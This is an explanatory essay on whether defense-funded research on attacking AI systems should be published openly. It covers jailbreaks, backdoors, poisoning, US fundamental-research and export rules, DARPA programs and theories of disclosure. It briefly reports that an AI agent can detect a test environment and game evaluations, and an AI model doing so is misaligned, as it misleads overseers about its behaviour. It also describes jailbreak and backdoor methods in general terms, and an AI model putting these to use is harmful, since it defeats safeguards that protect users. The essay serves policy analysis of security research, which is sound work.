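# Should Defense-Funded Research on Attacking AI Systems Be Published Openly?

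## The research, its defense sponsors and the dispute

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how AI systems fail under deliberate attack. Much of the work takes place at universities, and researchers usually publish the results as they do in the rest of computer science, in free papers that often include the code. Defense agencies fund some of this work because armed forces are adopting AI, expect opponents to attack it, and want to know its weaknesses. But a paper that explains how to break a model is also useful to attackers, and researchers disagree about how much detail to make public. Defense funding raises the further question of whether the work it supports should follow different rules.

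### Four kinds of finding

An adversarial attack is an input, or a change to training data, designed to make an AI system fail in a way the attacker chooses. In the textbook case, a researcher alters the pixels of a cat photograph too slightly to see, and an image classifier labels the cat a toaster. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) note in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* that attacks on language models mostly exploit wording and context instead.

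A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and obtains output it was meant to refuse. For example, a customer might get a cinema's chatbot to give away a film's ending, despite instructions never to do so, by asking it to speak as a character in the film. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a wide range of harmful requests.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 plainly hazardous prompts to eight models, then rewrote the prompts using jailbreak techniques already in circulation and sent them again. The share of unsafe answers rose from about 11% to about 19%. Role-play was among the most effective techniques. Three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers to the rewritten prompts, perhaps because they failed to understand them or detected signs of a jailbreak. All eight were open-weight models,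 so anyone can download their parameters and their makers cannot recall or repair every copy.

Kadali and Papalexakis used interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output, to compare the internal activity of eight models on ordinary prompts and on jailbreaks. They found that the two kinds separate early in the processing. They then skipped the layers (stages of processing) where the jailbreak signal was strong, which stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left 94 of 100 ordinary answers intact. This test used only one model, with its safety training already disabled, and included no algorithmically optimized attacks.

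Oversight evasion occurs when a model escapes the monitoring or limits set by its operators. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, describes a mild example in *AI Forge*, its 2026 guide for university teams. A capable AI agent can learn that it is in a test environment and game the evaluation, misleading the testers about what it will do elsewhere.

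### Who pays for it

Defense bodies already fund open work in this area, according to the acknowledgements in published papers. Kadali and Papalexakis thank the Army Research Office, which funds basic science for the US Army, and the civilian National Science Foundation (NSF). They add that the views are their own and that the government may distribute reprints.

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) lists the Office of Naval Research among its funding sources, along with the US Department of Agriculture, an NSF fellowship and research centers backed by IBM and Amazon. Kumar and Ahuja looked for the smallest set of internal changes that would make a model refuse jailbreaks that had previously worked. On one of Meta's Llama models, about six changes were enough on average, while earlier methods usually failed even after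 20. Their code is public.

Both studies lean towards defense. An older project, *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), went further by setting up a public archive of working jailbreak prompts, with 100 kinds of misuse to test them on and a leaderboard for attacks and defenses. The Army Research Office supported two of the twelve authors, and armasuisse Science and Technology, part of Switzerland's defense procurement agency, supported a third. The models in that study are long out of date, but it remains a clear precedent for military money supporting an open collection of attacks. More recently, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) had one author partly supported by DARPA. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone plants in a model and can later trigger.

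These acknowledgements show that a researcher received money, but not that an agency asked for the particular paper or read it before publication. Money from different sponsors is also mixed, so it is often impossible to tell which sponsor funded which result.

National policy has since made the link explicit. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July, recommends a technology program led by DARPA on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, in collaboration with NSF and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Control" here means techniques that keep a system within its operators' intent, so it includes research on how systems evade oversight. "Robustness" means that a system keeps working under deliberate attack. The plan recommends this work because developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and an unpredictable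 system is hard to use where lives are at stake. NSF and DARPA announced the resulting program, AI Forge, in 2026. The plan also asks the government to create a supportive environment for open-weight models, although nobody can repair these models centrally once an attack on them is public.

### From open code to classified work

Researchers can release their work in several forms, and many papers combine them. The most open papers release everything. *TAO-Attack* (2026), a jailbreak paper with Chinese state funding, provides pseudo-code, settings and scripts so that others can reproduce the attack in full. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) also releases code and a benchmark, with a statement that the intended use is defensive, though such a statement does little to stop someone who downloads the code to do harm.

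A less open approach is to publish the attack tool but withhold the prompts it produces. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) describes an automated attack whose developers promised to release the code and model files without restriction, but not a collection of finished attack prompts. They reasoned that using such prompts takes no technical skill or computing power.

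Researchers can also delay publication through coordinated disclosure. They first report a flaw to those who can fix it, then publish after it is fixed or after an agreed waiting period, called an embargo. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025), the researchers released their code only after contacting the companies that run public AI assistants. They also redacted the attack examples and withheld the generated prompts. Chao and colleagues likewise showed their archive to leading AI companies before making it public.

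Under gated access, researchers share sensitive details only with vetted people and publish the rest. *ADVERSA* (2026) withholds two of its test objectives and the prompts that worked against commercial models, but offers summaries of those objectives to verified safety researchers. The researcher did not warn any companies, since the general approach was already in the literature. Maple and colleagues are stricter, publishing overall results and scoring rules but letting only authorized auditors and trusted researchers inspect the prompts, templates and code, under controlled conditions.

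Other restrictions, unlike these voluntary arrangements, leave the decision to someone other than the researcher. Prepublication review requires the researcher to show a paper to a sponsor or board, which may also have the power to block its publication. Classification is the strictest restriction, allowing only people with a security clearance and a need to know to read the work.

Researchers have not settled on a norm for publication. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a review of 54 papers on AI agents built for hacking, found that 27 released their source code or prompts and 27 withheld them. The papers that withheld them were no more likely to take a specific countermeasure, such as reporting a flaw, restricting access or giving defenders advice tailored to language models. Only four in each group did so.

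### What the two sides claim

Supporters of openness argue that defenders cannot prepare for attacks they don't know about, that determined attackers will find the methods anyway, and that secrecy keeps bad research from being corrected. Opponents reply that some flaws have no fix, that a good paper lets less skilled people do what only experts could do before, and that rival states also read published research.

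Defenders need published attacks to build and test their tools. Kadali and Papalexakis trained their detector on one public set of jailbreak prompts and tested it on another, and Kumar and Ahuja worked from a published set of 10,800 attacks. Yet Kadali and Papalexakis also write that the growing supply of such prompts in repositories, research artifacts and forums "exacerbates" the problem they are trying to solve. Publication can help both defenders and attackers, and the balance depends on which group uses the material more.

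One argument for publishing is rediscovery, the idea that attackers will find the same flaw or method independently. *Hidden State Poisoning* argues that withholding would leave practitioners ignorant of threats that adversaries could uncover on their own. Chao and colleagues argue more simply that the code for most jailbreak attacks was already public, so a malicious user could generate prompts without their archive. That is a fair defense of publishing a collection of known attacks, but a weaker one for the first paper to describe a new attack.

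The most concrete evidence for open publication concerns errors. Chao and colleagues complained that many jailbreak studies could not be reproduced, partly because researchers withheld their prompts. They checked six automatic judges, the programs that decide whether an attack has worked, against the majority vote of three human experts. A judge from a 2023 attack paper, which only matched strings of text, agreed with the experts 56% of the time and counted 64% of failed attacks as successes. Success rates that depend on such a judge can be badly inflated, and outsiders are unlikely to notice unless they can see the prompts and answers. Gated review can catch some of these errors, depending on who gets access. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that their own evaluator's error rate is still above target, and the outside review they report of the attack code came from one member organization.

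The case for restriction starts with the difficulty of fixing vulnerable models. A company can change a model that runs on its own servers, but no one can change every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Publication is just as hard to undo, so Maple and colleagues treated each decision to disclose as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. Their second motive for restriction was that developers can train a model to pass a test whose questions are public.

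The argument about skill depends on uplift, meaning what a publication adds to an attacker's ability beyond what was already available. Maple and colleagues ask whether a release merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. Even researchers who favor openness apply a similar test. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* judges the added risk of its code to be marginal, but withholds the ready-made prompts that anyone could paste. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks, argues that a clear map helps defenders more than it helps adversaries who would read several dozen papers anyway. That may be true of patient adversaries, but a good survey most helps people who would never have read those papers.

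Rivals do read the work. *JailMeter* (2026), a study of how to evaluate jailbreaks, received funding from China's National Natural Science Foundation and cites JailbreakBench, which had US Army support. This is civilian science using a public benchmark for its stated purpose, and is not evidence of military use. Americans can likewise read *TAO-Attack*, which received funding from the same foundation and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A US rule against publishing would stop the flow of research from the US to China but leave comparable attacks in print.

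### What a defense sponsor might change

The points so far apply no matter who funded the research, because a jailbreak works equally well whether the Navy or Amazon paid for its discovery. Defense funding could still matter in three ways.

A sponsor has legal leverage because it can write prepublication review into a contract. That can take a project out of what US policy calls fundamental research, whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly. Export rules may then apply inside the laboratory, since the law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national within the country as a "deemed export". For a university department with many foreign students, that would change who can work on the project.

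The sponsor may also want to use the attacks. If a military knows how to defeat the AI in an opponent's systems, that knowledge loses value once the opponent reads about it and fixes the flaw. The agency then has a reason for secrecy that can conflict with the interests of civilians who rely on similar models. DARPA describes AI Forge in defensive terms, as a way to make systems understandable, controllable and secure, and the guide does not ask universities for attacks on other countries' AI. But the guide begins from the integration of AI "into warfighting functions", and anyone who builds a defense needs to test it against realistic attacks, which can also be used offensively.

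Withholding findings and publishing them can both also damage trust in a defense agency. Outsiders cannot tell whether an agency that withholds findings is protecting the public or keeping a weapon, while publishing everything may lead to complaints that taxpayers are arming their adversaries. The standard disclaimer that a paper's views are the researchers' own does not resolve either concern.

Mixed funding makes any rule based on the sponsor awkward to apply. A special rule for Navy-funded research would cover Kumar and Ahuja's paper because of one grant among several. If IBM and Amazon had paid for all of it, the rule would not apply, but the paper would be just as useful to an attacker.

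## What funding terms and export rules allow

US policy on fundamental research lets universities publish most of their Pentagon-funded research without prior government approval. The policy covers studies of how to break AI systems just as it covers studies of new alloys. The exceptions depend on the wording of a few documents and on what the university signs.

### The directive of 1985

President Reagan's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called National Security Decision Directive 189 or NSDD-189, set the rules for information from federally funded science. Officials believed that the Soviet bloc was collecting American technology to strengthen its armed forces. But a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, sponsored by the Defense Department and NSF, found that technology was leaking by many routes and that open university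 research was a minor one.

NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results are ordinarily published. It excludes proprietary research and the design and production of goods, whose results companies and governments normally keep to themselves. The definition does not take into account how dangerous a particular result is. Computer scientists ordinarily publish jailbreaks, so a new jailbreak easily qualifies.

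Under the directive, the results of such research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and an agency that needs to control them for national security has to classify them. The agency must consider classification before it awards a grant and review the grant periodically afterwards, so an open project could in principle become secret partway through. It may not leave a project unclassified and then demand a veto over its papers. Classified work needs cleared staff and secure rooms, and few university departments could do it with their usual mix of students.

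Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, limits classification to information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. The Pentagon can therefore classify results it paid for, but usually not results that IBM paid for.

Later officials reaffirmed the policy. In June 2008 John Young, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told defense agencies not to put security restrictions on unclassified fundamental research. *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, describes this as a response to complaints about restrictions that had multiplied after September 11, 2001. Young's successor, Ashton Carter, issued nearly identical guidance in May 2010. FAS (2010) reported that Carter also told program managers not to run fundamental research in a way that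 brought it under export controls or limited foreign researchers' involvement.

Carter's memo nevertheless has a wider exception than Reagan's directive, NSDD-189. The directive allows restrictions on unclassified work only where "applicable U.S. Statutes" provide for them. The memo also allows restrictions under regulations and executive orders, which the executive branch can issue without Congress. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article from the period, argued that academics had greeted the directive with relief but that, on closer reading, it had a loophole that could let the administration tighten control again. The directive is also only executive policy, so a president could replace it without asking Congress.

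### Which papers need the Pentagon's approval

The Department of Defense's *Presentation of DoD-Related Scientific and Technical Papers at Meetings* (2016), or DoD Instruction 5230.27, sets out procedures for carrying out the directive. Under the instruction, papers that result from unclassified fundamental research are exempt from prepublication review unless a statute, regulation or executive order requires it. Contractors doing other work must submit their papers for review if their contract requires it.

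The instruction identifies fundamental research mainly by where the money comes from and where the work takes place. The Pentagon divides its research spending into numbered budget activities. Work under Budget Activity 1, basic research, counts as fundamental whether a university or a company does it. Work under Budget Activity 2, applied research, counts if a university does it on campus. An applied study of adversarial attacks would therefore qualify on a university campus but not automatically in a company's laboratory.

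The instruction allows an exception in "rare and exceptional circumstances" if two conditions are met. The applied research must be highly likely to disclose how military systems perform or manufacturing technologies that are unique and critical to defense, and the parties must have recorded the restrictions in the contract or grant. A paper on fooling a widely used image classifier discloses nothing about a military system, but a paper showing when a particular military drone fails to recognize its targets would disclose how that drone performs. A program manager could insist on restrictions before signing the award for the drone research.

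The instruction requires managers to decide whether work is fundamental before they invite proposals, and to write any publication limits into the award. A manager who becomes uneasy on seeing a draft two years later cannot impose a new review. Researchers with concerns about a paper on attacking AI systems can ask the department for advice, which it offers only when it has staff to spare. Officials may reply that they have no objection, or that presenting the work publicly would not be in the interest of national security, in which case they must give reasons. An objection does not legally bar the presentation, so the researchers still decide whether to go ahead.

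DARPA follows the same division. It requires no prepublication review for unclassified fundamental research, whether the university holds the main award or a subaward. Other awards carry a clause that forbids publication outside the project team "without prior written approval of DARPA's Public Release Center". Researchers should request approval at least three weeks ahead. Press releases always need approval, even when they concern fundamental research, so a university can post a jailbreak paper without DARPA's review but needs approval for a press release about it. DARPA's instructions are slightly inconsistent. A later passage on procedure, under a heading that covers both kinds of research, tells awardees to submit all material they intend to publish, so a cautious university office might submit exempt papers.

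DARPA's policy on fundamental research keeps awards free of publication restrictions, export controls and citizenship requirements, with two exceptions. One repeats the Pentagon's wording on military systems and manufacturing technologies. The other applies when control is "necessary for national security reasons". Under NSDD-189, classification is the way to impose such control, but DARPA's policy omits this, which gives the agency more room to impose controls than the directive does.

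Proposers must argue that their work is fundamental research, but DARPA reserves "sole discretion" to decide whether it qualifies. If DARPA selects a proposal that does not qualify, it can help the university revise the work plan until it does, or require the university to accept restrictions as a condition of the award. A university that wants to publish has the most influence before it signs.

### What export law exempts

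The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply in the United States regardless of who pays for the research. The EAR cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. For a research paper, the first question is whether the material is already public.

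Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, unclassified technology or software is "published" once it is available to the public without limits on sharing it further. Posting it on an open website or distributing it at a conference open to the interested public is enough. The exclusion for published material, in section 734.7, also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that a researcher sends to co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organizers abroad, as long as the researcher intends to make it public if it is accepted.

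Section 734.8 protects work at an earlier stage by excluding from the export rules technology and software that arise during or result from fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish them. A laboratory can therefore discuss an unfinished attack with its foreign students. According to older guidance in BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the exclusion depends on the intention to publish, even if no journal ever accepts the work. It does not cover controlled material brought in from outside. If a company lends a university restricted software to attack, the software remains restricted, but the university's own findings can still qualify for the exclusion.

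If neither exclusion applies, the material may be subject to the regulations, but exporting it may not require a license. That depends on whether the item is on the Commerce Control List, where it is going, who will receive it and how it will be used. Items that are subject to the regulations but not on the list are classified as EAR99, and exporters can send them to most countries without a license. An ordinary jailbreak prompt would probably be EAR99, if it counts as technology at all. For most AI attacks, losing the exclusion would therefore lead to paperwork and uncertainty more often than a prohibition.

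### How a restriction can forfeit the exclusion

The fundamental-research exclusion covers results only if the researchers are free to publish them. A sponsor may still check a paper for inventions it wants to patent, if the delay is temporary, or for its own confidential information included by mistake. If the researchers accept terms that let the sponsor refuse publication for other reasons, the exclusion no longer covers their results. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) warns staff in its guidance that accepting limits on team members' citizenship has the same effect.

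Sharing technology or source code with a foreign person in the United States can then count as a deemed export, which BIS treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Letting someone read the code or explaining it aloud can be enough. Permanent residents of the United States are not foreign persons under the rule, but most students on visas are. A professor with students from four countries could need to check whether each country requires a license before discussing the work at a group meeting.

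Results that lost the fundamental research exclusion regain it once the restrictions expire or the sponsor lifts them. Results under government security controls also qualify again once the researchers have satisfied all the controls and are free to publish. A standard contract reminder that export laws exist, or that the government may classify information, does not count as such a control. A voluntary government review does not remove the exclusion either, if the researchers release the work in line with the review's outcome.

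These rules can create more legal work for researchers who withhold material out of caution than for those who publish it. Technology or software that a researcher decides to keep restricted becomes subject to the EAR if it otherwise falls within the regulations' scope. A team that gives attack code only to vetted colleagues abroad may therefore have to establish whether it needs a license. Often it will not, but posting the code publicly would avoid the question. An embargo that the researchers choose for themselves should cause less trouble, because they still intend to publish and remain free to do so.

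### Code, weapons and hacking tools

Both exclusions in the EAR cover software as well as text, so a public repository of attack code generally has the same protection as the paper it accompanies. BIS makes two exceptions to the rule on published software. The first is for encryption software, which must meet extra conditions left over from a dispute in which courts considered whether source code is speech. The regulations can still cover encryption source code in electronic form even though they don't cover the same code in a printed book. The second is for files posted online that are ready for a machine tool or 3D printer to make a firearm or its frame or receiver.

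The firearm rule comes closest to a model for controlling attack code, because it separates knowledge from a file that someone can use without understanding it. Some jailbreak researchers already make a similar distinction by releasing an attack method but withholding the finished prompts. As of August 2026, the regulations had no such exception for prompts or adversarial attacks.

Military items fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. ITAR's exclusion covers fundamental research only at accredited universities and colleges in the United States, while the Commerce rule is not limited to universities. According to Stony Brook University's guidance for its researchers, university work does not qualify if the government funds it and attaches specific access and dissemination controls, or if the university or its researchers accept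 other restrictions on publishing the results. ITAR is unlikely to apply to an attack on a general chatbot, but it could well apply to technical details of how to defeat the AI in a particular missile.

Hacking tools are also subject to export controls. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate their export rules, agreed to control systems for creating, delivering or commanding "intrusion software". The term covers software designed to evade a computer's monitoring or defeat its protections, in order to take or alter data or make the machine run outside instructions. Security researchers objected that related limits on technology could catch ordinary bug reports. In 2017 the group exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, and BIS adopted the controls with that exemption in 2021. Vulnerability disclosure here means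 working with those responsible for fixing a flaw, so researchers who want to publish a flaw openly rely instead on the exclusion for published material. A jailbreak that only makes a chatbot answer a forbidden question does not obviously fit the definition of intrusion software, but a toolkit that uses a language model to break into networks might.

Britain and the European Union exempt information in the public domain and "basic scientific research" from export controls. Both define such research as work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles, and not aimed primarily at a specific practical goal. The US definition includes applied research, so it more clearly covers a university study that builds a working attack on a commercial product. European governments can also treat publication as an export, as Dutch officials did in 2012 when they required a license for a paper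 on bird flu. Britain also screens many foreign researchers and postgraduates in sensitive subjects, through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, before they can get a visa.

### Three DARPA programs

DARPA has funded work on attacking AI under different terms. Its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program began in 2019 and aimed to develop defenses that would work against many kinds of adversarial attack. In 2021 the agency publicized a set of open tools from the program, including a testbed called Armory, a dataset of physical attacks on image recognition, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defenses that IBM had started. The Pentagon therefore helped pay for attack code and encouraged outsiders to use it.

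A later program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), focuses on particular military uses. It aims to build a red team for AI-enabled battlefield systems, meaning a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. The team would learn how equipment fails in the field, and the Pentagon's exception protects that kind of information about military performance. General methods from the program could still be publishable, but a report on a specific vehicle would be unlikely to qualify as fundamental research. It would also be of little use to civilian defenders, who do not operate that vehicle.

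AI Forge's terms are closer to GARD's. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes the work as "fundamental AI research". Projects would last up to a year and typically receive between $750,000 and $3 million. Participants would have to share the resulting intellectual property within a forum of universities, AI companies and government bodies, "preferably under liberal open-source licensing". Because open licensing is only a preference, a team might meet the terms without releasing its code to the public.

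DARPA will also need to reconcile the request's citizenship terms with its own policy. It expects to require key personnel, such as lead investigators, to be US citizens or permanent residents. But under its policy, fundamental research has no citizenship requirements, and Carter told managers in his 2010 memo to avoid limits on foreign researchers. BIS lists restrictions on the participation of non-citizens as an example of a specific national security control. Such a limit would not stop the team from publishing once it had met the government's conditions and was free to publish, but it could leave the university unsure whether foreign students in other roles may see unpublished results. DARPA also asks universities in the request whether they can handle classified work and controlled unclassified information, which suggests that some projects could include work that is not open.

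### The same attack under two agreements

Suppose a university team discovers an adversarial attack that makes a widely used public object detector miss vehicles. The team includes a doctoral student on a visa, and it developed the attack without military data.

Under a DARPA grant for fundamental research, the student can work on the attack from the first day, because the results come from research that the team intends to publish. When the paper is ready, the team posts it with the code. DARPA reviews the university's press release but not the paper. None of the rules above requires the team to warn the detector's developers. If the researchers do warn them, it is because of their own ethics or a conference's policy.

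Now suppose a defense contractor with a restricted DARPA award hires the university to test the same detector. The university can ask for its share of the work to count as fundamental research, since DARPA accepts that a subaward may differ in status from the main award. If the request succeeds, the team is in much the same position as under the grant. If it fails, the subcontract carries the approval clause, so the team cannot publish without permission.

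The exclusion for fundamental research then no longer covers the attack, so the university has to work out how the EAR classify it. If the attack is EAR99, the student can probably continue, unless the contract itself bars foreign nationals. If it is on the control list, the university may need a license, depending on the student's citizenship. If DARPA later approves the paper without conditions, the exclusion covers the attack again and anyone may read it. If DARPA refuses, the paper stays unpublished, but another team that finds the same attack without defense funding is free to post it immediately.

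### The 2026 university audits

Other rules govern who may take part in defense-funded research. On August 17, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, ordered 30 academic institutions to review their ties with foreign entities of concern and report by August 31. To remain eligible for federal research funds, they had to examine their exposure of sensitive or export-controlled research and end problematic partnerships.

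The order covered institutions on the Section 1286 list, named for a provision of the 2019 defense authorization act, and groups associated with successors to the Chinese-funded Confucius Institutes. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon probes 30 U.S. academic institutions for potential ties to adversaries* (2026) put the list at 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. It also named the 30 American universities under review, which ranged from MIT, Harvard and Berkeley to Drake and Bryant. Officials did not explain why they had chosen them.

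By October all 30 universities had satisfied the department. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reported more than 80 actions related to ending relationships, some of them precautionary breaks with organizations not on the list. The figures come from the department, which had an interest in announcing a success, and they don't measure how much sensitive research anyone had lost. Experts quoted in August in Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026) thought the steady erosion of research ties harmed both countries.

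Braverman, Schroeder and Tom (2026) note in *DoD Orders 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Collaborations* that, even before the audits, the defense acts for 2025 and 2026 had reinforced limits on funding research that involves listed institutions. The three lawyers advise universities to sort their foreign relationships by risk rather than end them all automatically. The precautionary terminations suggest some universities went further than the list required.

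Before making an award for fundamental research, DARPA also reviews the main participants' foreign affiliations and funding for links to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Universities that later learn of a problem must report it within five business days. The Department of War updated its criteria for such reviews in March 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*, 2026). The criteria do not treat every foreign connection as disqualifying, and the department states that co-authorship alone is not sufficient cause to deny funding.

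None of these measures prevents publication. A Chinese university that lost an American partner in September can still download that partner's papers and code. There is still a sound reason to restrict collaboration, because partners get early results, access to equipment and practical knowledge that papers leave out. The case is strongest in fields such as materials or engines, where reproducing a result takes skills that people need years to develop. It is weaker for AI attacks, which outsiders can often reproduce from public code.

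The policy on research partners may eventually extend to publication. Braverman and colleagues expect that officials could apply similar concerns to research publishers and scientific societies if they came to view publication or peer review as a way of transferring controlled technology. This is a forecast by lawyers, and the August directive included no such order. Such an order would create the kind of control on publication that NSDD-189 tried to prevent.

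### Permission and judgment

A researcher can comply with all these rules and still publish something harmful. Research counts as fundamental if scientists ordinarily share results of that kind, and the EAR exclusion applies if the researchers are free to share their results and intend to. Neither test measures how much a result would help an attacker, so a universal jailbreak for every major open-weight model could pass both, while a minor fault in one army vehicle might fail.

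Government review would not necessarily close this gap. Under the Department of Defense instruction, reviewers look for classified information, technical data that the department may withhold, and anything else that law or policy restricts. They do not have to consider whether a civilian company has repaired its model, whether repair is possible, or how many people could use the attack. A paper could therefore pass review and still give criminals a working method. Fundamental research does not go through even this review, so the researchers who found the attack decide how much to release.

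## Theories of when publication helps attackers or defenders

Economists and philosophers have developed theories of when publication helps attackers more than defenders, mostly for software flaws, weapons or dangerous biology. In most of these theories, the answer depends on whether attackers would learn the method anyway and whether anyone can fix the flaw.

### What each side gains

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) applies an idea from international relations, the relative ease of attacking and defending, to scientific knowledge. It lists the conditions under which publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers more than defenders, or the reverse.

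How much publication helps attackers depends first on whether they would get the knowledge without it, either by rediscovering it or by learning it from another attacker who has. Researchers often argue that another group will soon publish the same result, or that their paper adds little to the existing literature. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude both arguments because they think each researcher should ask what decision the whole field ought to make. By that standard, the JailbreakBench team could not have defended its archive by pointing out that most attack code was already public. The standard is hard to follow when competitors ignore it, because the researcher gives up the credit and the method comes out anyway.

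Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some papers contain everything an attack requires, while others leave the reader with months of work. Defensive knowledge can help attackers too, since the design of a detector shows them what to avoid. Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a method but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". This range differs for each part of a release. A new insight matters most to strong groups that had nearly reached it themselves, while code matters most to weaker groups, because experts can write their own from the paper. Withholding finished jailbreak prompts therefore hinders amateurs but makes little difference to a state laboratory.

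Defenders gain little from a warning about a weakness they already knew about. If the warning is new to them, the benefit depends on how many people work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it spreads. For example, the owner of a website can repair it for every visitor at once, but fixing a weakness in door locks requires every building owner to act.

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that incentives in AI security direct less attention to defenses than to attacks. If so, too few people may be working on solutions, and a published attack may go unfixed for a long time. The paper grants that studying attacks first can be reasonable where researchers still don't understand the main threats.

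Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only the security effects of publication. It leaves out scientific progress, better monitoring of research spending and civilian involvement in science, so a paper that makes misuse somewhat easier could still be worth publishing. Monitoring and civilian involvement matter particularly for defense-funded work, because taxpayers have few other ways to see what they paid for.

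### Why software is a poor guide

People in computer security generally favor disclosing flaws, at least after warning the vendor. Shevlane and Dafoe think this is often right for software. A vendor can usually write a patch within weeks and deliver it automatically over the internet, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Other people are also likely to find the same flaw.

These conditions often fail outside computer security. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing was normal. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build better shelters against nuclear weapons.

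AI researchers have borrowed arguments from the debate over disclosing software flaws. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, calling the delay an experiment in responsible disclosure. Two master's students at Brown University built and published a copy to show that withholding the model was futile. One of them criticized the delay of several months by comparing it with software embargoes, which often last about a month.

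Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much AI misuse exploits social habits, which people can't change as quickly as they can patch software. Criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone, for example, exploited the useful habit of recognizing people by their voices. Programs that detect AI output may help, but attackers can train their own systems to evade them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and that it would do so more often in AI than in computer security.

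Their examples involve AI used against people, whereas jailbreaks and adversarial attacks target the AI itself. These attacks are more like software flaws, since a company may be able to change the model or add a filter. But the weakness may come from how models learn rather than from a faulty line of code, and people who have downloaded an open-weight model may never install a fix. The presumption used for software could therefore be right for a gap in one company's filter and wrong for a universal jailbreak of open-weight models.

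### Ideas, details and attention

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished several forms. A "data hazard" comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An "idea hazard" comes from a general idea that a capable reader can develop alone. An "attention hazard" arises when someone points out which of many known possibilities is especially potent.

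Partial release can reduce one of these hazards while leaving others. Withholding the prompts from a jailbreak paper reduces the data hazard, but skilled attackers still learn that a universal jailbreak exists and is worth searching for. A leaderboard of known attacks mainly creates an attention hazard, because readers no longer have to test dozens of methods themselves.

Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom notes that when adversaries notice someone hiding an idea, they may conclude that it is worth having. A defense agency would take that risk if it suddenly withdrew a scheduled conference talk.

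Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, and warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that many insiders get their power mainly from access to secrets, so they unsurprisingly regard publication as dangerous. An agency's judgment that a paper is too risky therefore deserves some skepticism, as does a researcher's judgment when publishing would help their career.

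### How long to wait

Economists have treated disclosure as a question of timing. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu modeled a public-interest body that decides how long to keep a flaw secret and a vendor that decides when to release a patch. A vendor that bears only part of its customers' losses has a reason to delay the patch, and a disclosure deadline pushes it to act sooner. The best policy is therefore to give the vendor enough time to write a patch before publishing the flaw, but not so much that the pressure is lost.

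A later model adds a hacker who chooses whether to search for unknown flaws and users who choose whether to install updates. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* finds that disclosure can be the best policy only when searching takes the hacker little effort. In that case the hacker will attack anyway, and disclosure at least protects people who update. When searching is harder, disclosure may give the hacker a flaw that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

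*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) identifies three requirements for an embargo to work: attackers must not already know about the flaw, the vendor must patch it before they find it, and users must install the patch before attackers can use it to work out the flaw. AI is making these requirements harder to meet. AI agents make it easier to discover flaws independently, and the time needed to turn a patch into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. A patch can therefore reveal a flaw even if nobody publishes a paper about it.

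Landolt and colleagues propose giving defenders new AI models before attackers can get them. In their simulation, giving both sides the same better model made attacks about a quarter more frequent and barely changed defenders' losses. Giving defenders the model first removed that increase. Defenders have more to do than attackers, because they must test a patch, release it and wait for people to install it. The same reasoning would support restricting access to a tool that finds jailbreaks automatically, if developers used the head start to repair their models.

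### A worked example

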